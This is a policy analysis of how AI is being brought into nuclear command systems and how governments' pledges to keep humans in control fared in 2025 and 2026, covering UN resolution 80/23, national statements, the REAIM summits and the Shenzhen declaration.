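US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, already uses AI. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). In August, *STRATCOM* (Salem 2026) reported him as saying that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising its nuclear command systems.

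Correll told a conference in Tampa that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, giving leaders more warning, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He said it can also support decisions and run war games that quickly model possible missions. He added that AI would not replace humans for "key decisions", and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into service.

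These uses fall mostly in the "informing" stage, which the 2022 wording covers but the Biden–Xi wording does not. Correll's assurance about key decisions is closer to the Biden–Xi statement than to the fuller US pledge of 2022. He may have been speaking loosely to an audience of intelligence officials. But he did not explain who checks the AI's output before it reaches a commander, and the 2022 pledge depends on that.

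*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out a serious case for using AI in early warning. AI could make warnings more accurate because it can process so much data so quickly. It could raise fewer false alarms like the one in 1983, when a better system might have recognised sunlight on clouds. It could also miss fewer real attacks, which would make a surprise attack less likely to succeed and so less tempting. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. Pessimists point to the false alarms of the Cold War and the failures of automated systems in other fields.

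Both sides could be right about different systems. An AI that supplements existing sensors, and lets an officer compare its output with theirs, offers most of the benefit at modest risk. One that merges everything into a single score leaves the officer unable to check it. Whether the extra minutes go to deliberation also depends on policy, since a military can just as easily use them to act sooner.

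### Proposals for putting the principle into practice

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the principle of a human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient". In the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he points to the lack of definitions and accountability, but he worries more that AI will distort the information and options that reach leaders while leaving them formally in charge. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, makes a similar argument in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026). He calls the Lima agreement "an important starting point" but argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions.

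Governments have not agreed on what human control means even for conventional weapons, so it would be hard to start with an agreed definition for nuclear weapons. In UN discussions of autonomous weapons, the United States prefers to talk about carrying out commanders' intentions, not control, and Russia considers any notion of "meaningful" control inappropriate. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states discuss particular functions of their command systems and identify which features of AI they find destabilising. A 2024 UN report offers some material for this. Many states cited in it think an operator needs enough information about the system and its setting, and the ability to exercise judgement, limit the system's tasks, change its objectives and switch it off. Applied to early warning, such a list would at least require that an officer could see the raw sensor data behind a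 score.

Governments can also act without waiting for their rivals. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check on whether nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct one that takes account of AI. Reviewers could previously assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but both assumptions may fail for AI. Reviewers would also need unusual expertise, because the people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review could also cover training. Tao recommends showing operators how their AI fails, which is cheap and worked in the experiment.

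Kimball wants technical barriers, which he calls "firebreaks", to stop automated systems from taking any step towards nuclear use without human approval. AI that assists early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority. The hardware would then enforce the promise in the Lima statement and guard against software errors and hackers as well as bad policy. It would not prevent an AI-assisted version of the 1983 false alarm in which a person believes the warning and passes it on to the launch system. Kimball's separate proposal to keep AI-assisted software out of choosing nuclear targets, both in war plans and during a conflict, goes further towards addressing that risk.

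Other states would find it hard to confirm any of this. Kimball suggests that states regularly tell a standing group of experts how they use AI in nuclear command and what they do to reduce the risks. These reports would oblige governments to state what they think they have promised, though they would not prove compliance.

The Arms Control Association also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Doing so would give leaders time to question a warning, whether or not AI had produced it. Of all the proposals, this one most directly addresses the pressure that makes automation attractive. It also seems the furthest from happening, since Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning or similar postures appear to be holding to them more firmly.

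## How the commitment fared in 2025 and 2026

In the two years after Lima, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states declared in some form that people would stay in control of nuclear weapons, but none of the nine voted for a UN resolution that demanded it.

### The General Assembly's demand

Mexico introduced the resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee in October 2025, after consultations that began in July. It told delegates that the text set up no new process and had no budget implications, according to the machine-made record in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General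 Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human "control and oversight" of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" this principle and stating that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to voluntarily inform relevant forums about how they carry out these policies.

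The Assembly's demand is broader than the Lima statement or the 2022 wording because it covers whole systems, including sensors and communication links. On its face, it would rule out sending a machine's warning straight to a leader without human oversight. But the Assembly, like the governments behind the earlier texts, did not define its terms.

The preamble takes note of the Lima statement and calls for similar declarations. It also quotes the 2022 wording but credits it only to France and Britain, although the United States helped to write it. It does not mention the Blueprint, even though dozens of states without nuclear weapons had accepted the same words there. Mexico did not explain the choice when it introduced the text. It may have wanted to quote the nuclear-armed states' own promises back to them.

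### Why the nuclear-armed states held back

In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, complained that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. France then repeated the 2022 wording in full, so the three governments had not changed their minds about the principle.

The complaint about balance does little to explain a vote against the text, because other states that shared it did not vote against. Australia wanted more balance and voted yes, as did Switzerland, which told the committee that the text could have better highlighted how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan also wanted more balance and abstained, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

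A more likely obstacle is that Resolution 80/23 asks nuclear-weapon states to publish how they put the principle into practice, which would invite questions about some of their most secret systems. The Blueprint only repeated the three powers' sentence and asked nothing more of them.

Habit probably mattered too. The same French statement lists five other resolutions on nuclear disarmament that the three could not support, and governments that routinely vote against such texts would probably have voted against this one whether or not they feared its effects. Mennesson and Harjani may still be right to read the opposition of four of the five nuclear-weapon states as a sign that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations, which those states wanted to guard against.

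No government forced a separate vote on the demand for human control. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that only two paragraphs went to separate votes: one on the technical weaknesses of AI and one that put the subject on the provisional agenda for autumn 2026. In the Assembly, eight states opposed even the agenda paragraph.

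Russia objected on broader grounds. Its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature" and wanted states with nuclear weapons to discuss the matter first, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. He added that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so they could interpret any commitment differently. He was right about the definitions, but the Arms Control Association records that in December 2024 Russia had opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. Russia's opposition to the available terms makes it very hard for governments to agree on definitions.

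The states that abstained raised milder objections. Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan argued that the resolution ignored risks beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how states manage these systems and disclose information about them. India said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI in NC3 needed more study and that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized".

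Egypt voted yes but complained that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear-weapon states, and that those states "still elected to turn their back".

The governments behind the REAIM summits did not all support the resolution. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, voted against it. The Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and Spain did not oppose it, but none explained its vote. The Netherlands and South Korea were promoting their own resolution on military AI in general, which the Assembly adopted the same day.

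### What governments have promised since Seoul

Most of the nuclear-armed states have been more willing to make their own statements. The table below draws on the Arms Control Association's list and the French statement at the UN.

| State | Occasion | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | The "execution" of presidential decisions on nuclear use |
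| United States | Report to the NPT Review Conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Joint explanation of vote, October 2025 | As in the 2022 wording |
| France | Report to the NPT Review Conference, 2026 | As in the 2022 wording |
| Russia | Report to the NPT Review Conference, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons", where human judgment has "a decisive role" |
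| China | White paper on arms control, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Reply to the UN on military AI | "Nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

The Association lists nothing for Israel or North Korea.

Section 1638 is the only item in the table that a legislature enacted, so a president cannot withdraw it alone. Congress states there that using AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a presidential decision. That clause would not stop software from briefing the president without human supervision.

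The Trump administration's May 2026 report is broader because it keeps the word "informing". In it, the administration promises a human "in the loop" in all cases but leaves out the phrase "all actions critical to", which the Pentagon used in 2022. An official could read the new version as requiring one person somewhere in each stage, instead of one at every critical step. The administration may only have been shortening a long sentence. Either way, it retained the commitment while abandoning much of its predecessor's diplomacy on military AI.

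Russia's report came two years after Dean asked Moscow to match the Western pledge. In the Association's machine translation, it says human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role", with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. This describes what Russia says it already does, and "a decisive role" is weaker than "control". Still, the report is the first Russian entry on the Association's list to deal specifically with nuclear weapons.

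In its white paper, China calls for human control of weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions", but the sentence does not single out nuclear weapons. Its concern is also narrower than the worry that a leader might act on bad information. In its reply, Pakistan now explicitly "supports" human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges others to endorse it, which clears up a doubt the Blueprint had left.

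The Arms Control Association calls all this a "broad but loose consensus". It also found that, as of July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to apply or enforce the principle.

The NPT Review Conference, which could have turned some of these parallel statements into a common text, ended in May 2026 without agreement on an outcome document. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that it failed even after the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. With so little agreement on the treaty itself, the conference was never likely to produce shared wording on AI.

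### From A Coruña to Shenzhen

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The outcome text, REAIM's Pathways to Action, does not mention nuclear weapons in any of its 28 paragraphs. The text builds on the Blueprint, so its endorsers did not disown the Blueprint's sentence on human control, but they did not repeat it. They took note of the Assembly's general resolution on military AI but did not mention resolution 80/23.

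The new text is better than the Blueprint on implementation, where Harjani had criticised the Blueprint for offering no guidance. It calls on states to keep audit trails, learn from incidents and consider crisis-communication arrangements. It suggests appointing a national official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate the work. Several of these measures would be useful in NC3.

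The provision closest to the nuclear pledge concerns decision-support systems, which should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". But the next sentence requires only the human involvement "appropriate" to the setting and the task. Perhaps the drafters thought a sentence on nuclear weapons would cause more trouble than it was worth so soon after the UN vote, though this is a guess.

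If the commitment was left out of the declaration to attract the largest military powers, the omission did not work. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country endorsed the text. China had also declined to endorse the Seoul document, but the United States reversed its position, having endorsed the outcomes of both earlier summits.

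Depp had suggested taking the nuclear clause to the regular meetings of the P5. Officials from the five states met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), but no government has publicly described what they discussed. France, as chair, had announced in April that the topics were strategic risks, fissile material, nuclear testing and strategic stability. AI could come up under strategic risks or strategic stability, but France did not name it.

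On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. Xinhua published the full text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last point, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI.

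This was a missed opportunity, since all three governments had already made some statement about human control and could easily have agreed on a sentence. But it doesn't imply much more than that, because the whole declaration is very short and its other points deal with UN reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court.

The Shenzhen declaration therefore did not reaffirm the Lima statement, and the Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, contains no joint US–Chinese statement on the subject after Lima. Under Trump, the Lima commitment has depended on separate assurances from each government. In its report of May 2026, the US government promises more than Biden and Xi did, while the sentence in China's white paper is less specific. Neither government appears to have withdrawn the commitment.

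### Extending the pledge to other military AI

The simplest explanation for how far the pledge got is that governments gave up almost nothing by making it. Perry World House observes that governments found the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons by itself "relatively easy to disavow", and that they have still not formally committed to renouncing it. Sullivan had said much the same in Lima. If this explanation is right, the pledge is a poor guide to whether governments would make similar pledges about military uses of AI that their armed forces want.

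Three votes in the General Assembly on 1 December 2025 allow a rough test:

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against | Nuclear-armed states abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in NC3 | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea | China, India, Pakistan |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | China |
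| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | None |

These figures are consistent with the argument, even though the supposedly easy subject won the least support, because the resolutions asked for different things. The one on autonomous weapons called for more work on the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". The one on military AI in general arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. A government could vote for either without accepting any limit on its own forces, whereas resolution 80/23 demanded that states with nuclear weapons follow a rule.

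Later events confirm that the larger majorities commit governments to little. In the 2025 committee vote, 156 states supported the resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts the figure at 163 for autumn 2026. That November, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons closed in Geneva without making clear whether binding negotiations would begin, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Most governments therefore agree to keep talking about autonomous weapons but have no common rule, while most of the nuclear-armed states accept the outline of a rule on nuclear launch but hardly discuss it. Both outcomes fit the view that governments agree to what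 requires the least of them.

Vague wording may have helped as well. Every state in the table of national statements could choose wording that suited it, and nobody asked what it would mean in a particular command centre. Yet Russia cited the lack of agreed definitions when it voted against resolution 80/23, and India cited it when it abstained. Governments seem comfortable with vagueness in a promise they write and interpret themselves, but it becomes a risk when a hundred other governments may offer their own interpretations.

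A vague promise would also be less useful for conventional weapons. Armed forces regularly use drones and targeting software, so cases that need a clear answer would soon arise. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a vague promise about nuclear launch can go untested for decades.

The American vote on military AI in general shows that mild wording may not be enough either. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted no in 2025. The main practical step in the new text was a three-day meeting to exchange views, yet the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" and promised to reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI". In its *Explanation of vote*, it added that it welcomed discussions with other nations if they took place outside the UN. Three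 months later the United States declined to endorse the A Coruña text, which came from such discussions, so the UN was evidently not its only objection.

The United States kept its commitment to human control over nuclear weapons throughout this change of policy, probably because American officials regard it as a rule about the president's authority, which is much older than the current debate on AI. That makes the commitment durable but hard to copy for other military uses of AI, since few of them have a long-standing rule about who decides.

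Perry World House is more hopeful. It thinks AI could be one of the more promising routes to reducing nuclear risks, partly because the alternatives are weak. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and traditional arms control may not suit three large nuclear powers. Concern about AI, by contrast, has created some momentum for cooperation.

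The institute also answers two common objections. AI changes quickly, but armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. Private companies develop much of the technology, but as a result some testing practices and standards are already public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

The point about slow adoption is persuasive, but the one about public standards is less so, because a shared testing standard would not show a rival where a state uses AI in its NC3 systems or who checks the output. The claim of momentum also looks weaker after the American reversal and the silence in Shenzhen. Washington has shown some interest of a different kind. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) predicts that AI "will increase confidence in arms control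 agreements". An exchange on how AI might help to monitor such agreements could appeal to an administration that dislikes talk of restrictions, and it could start in the dialogue promised in Shenzhen.
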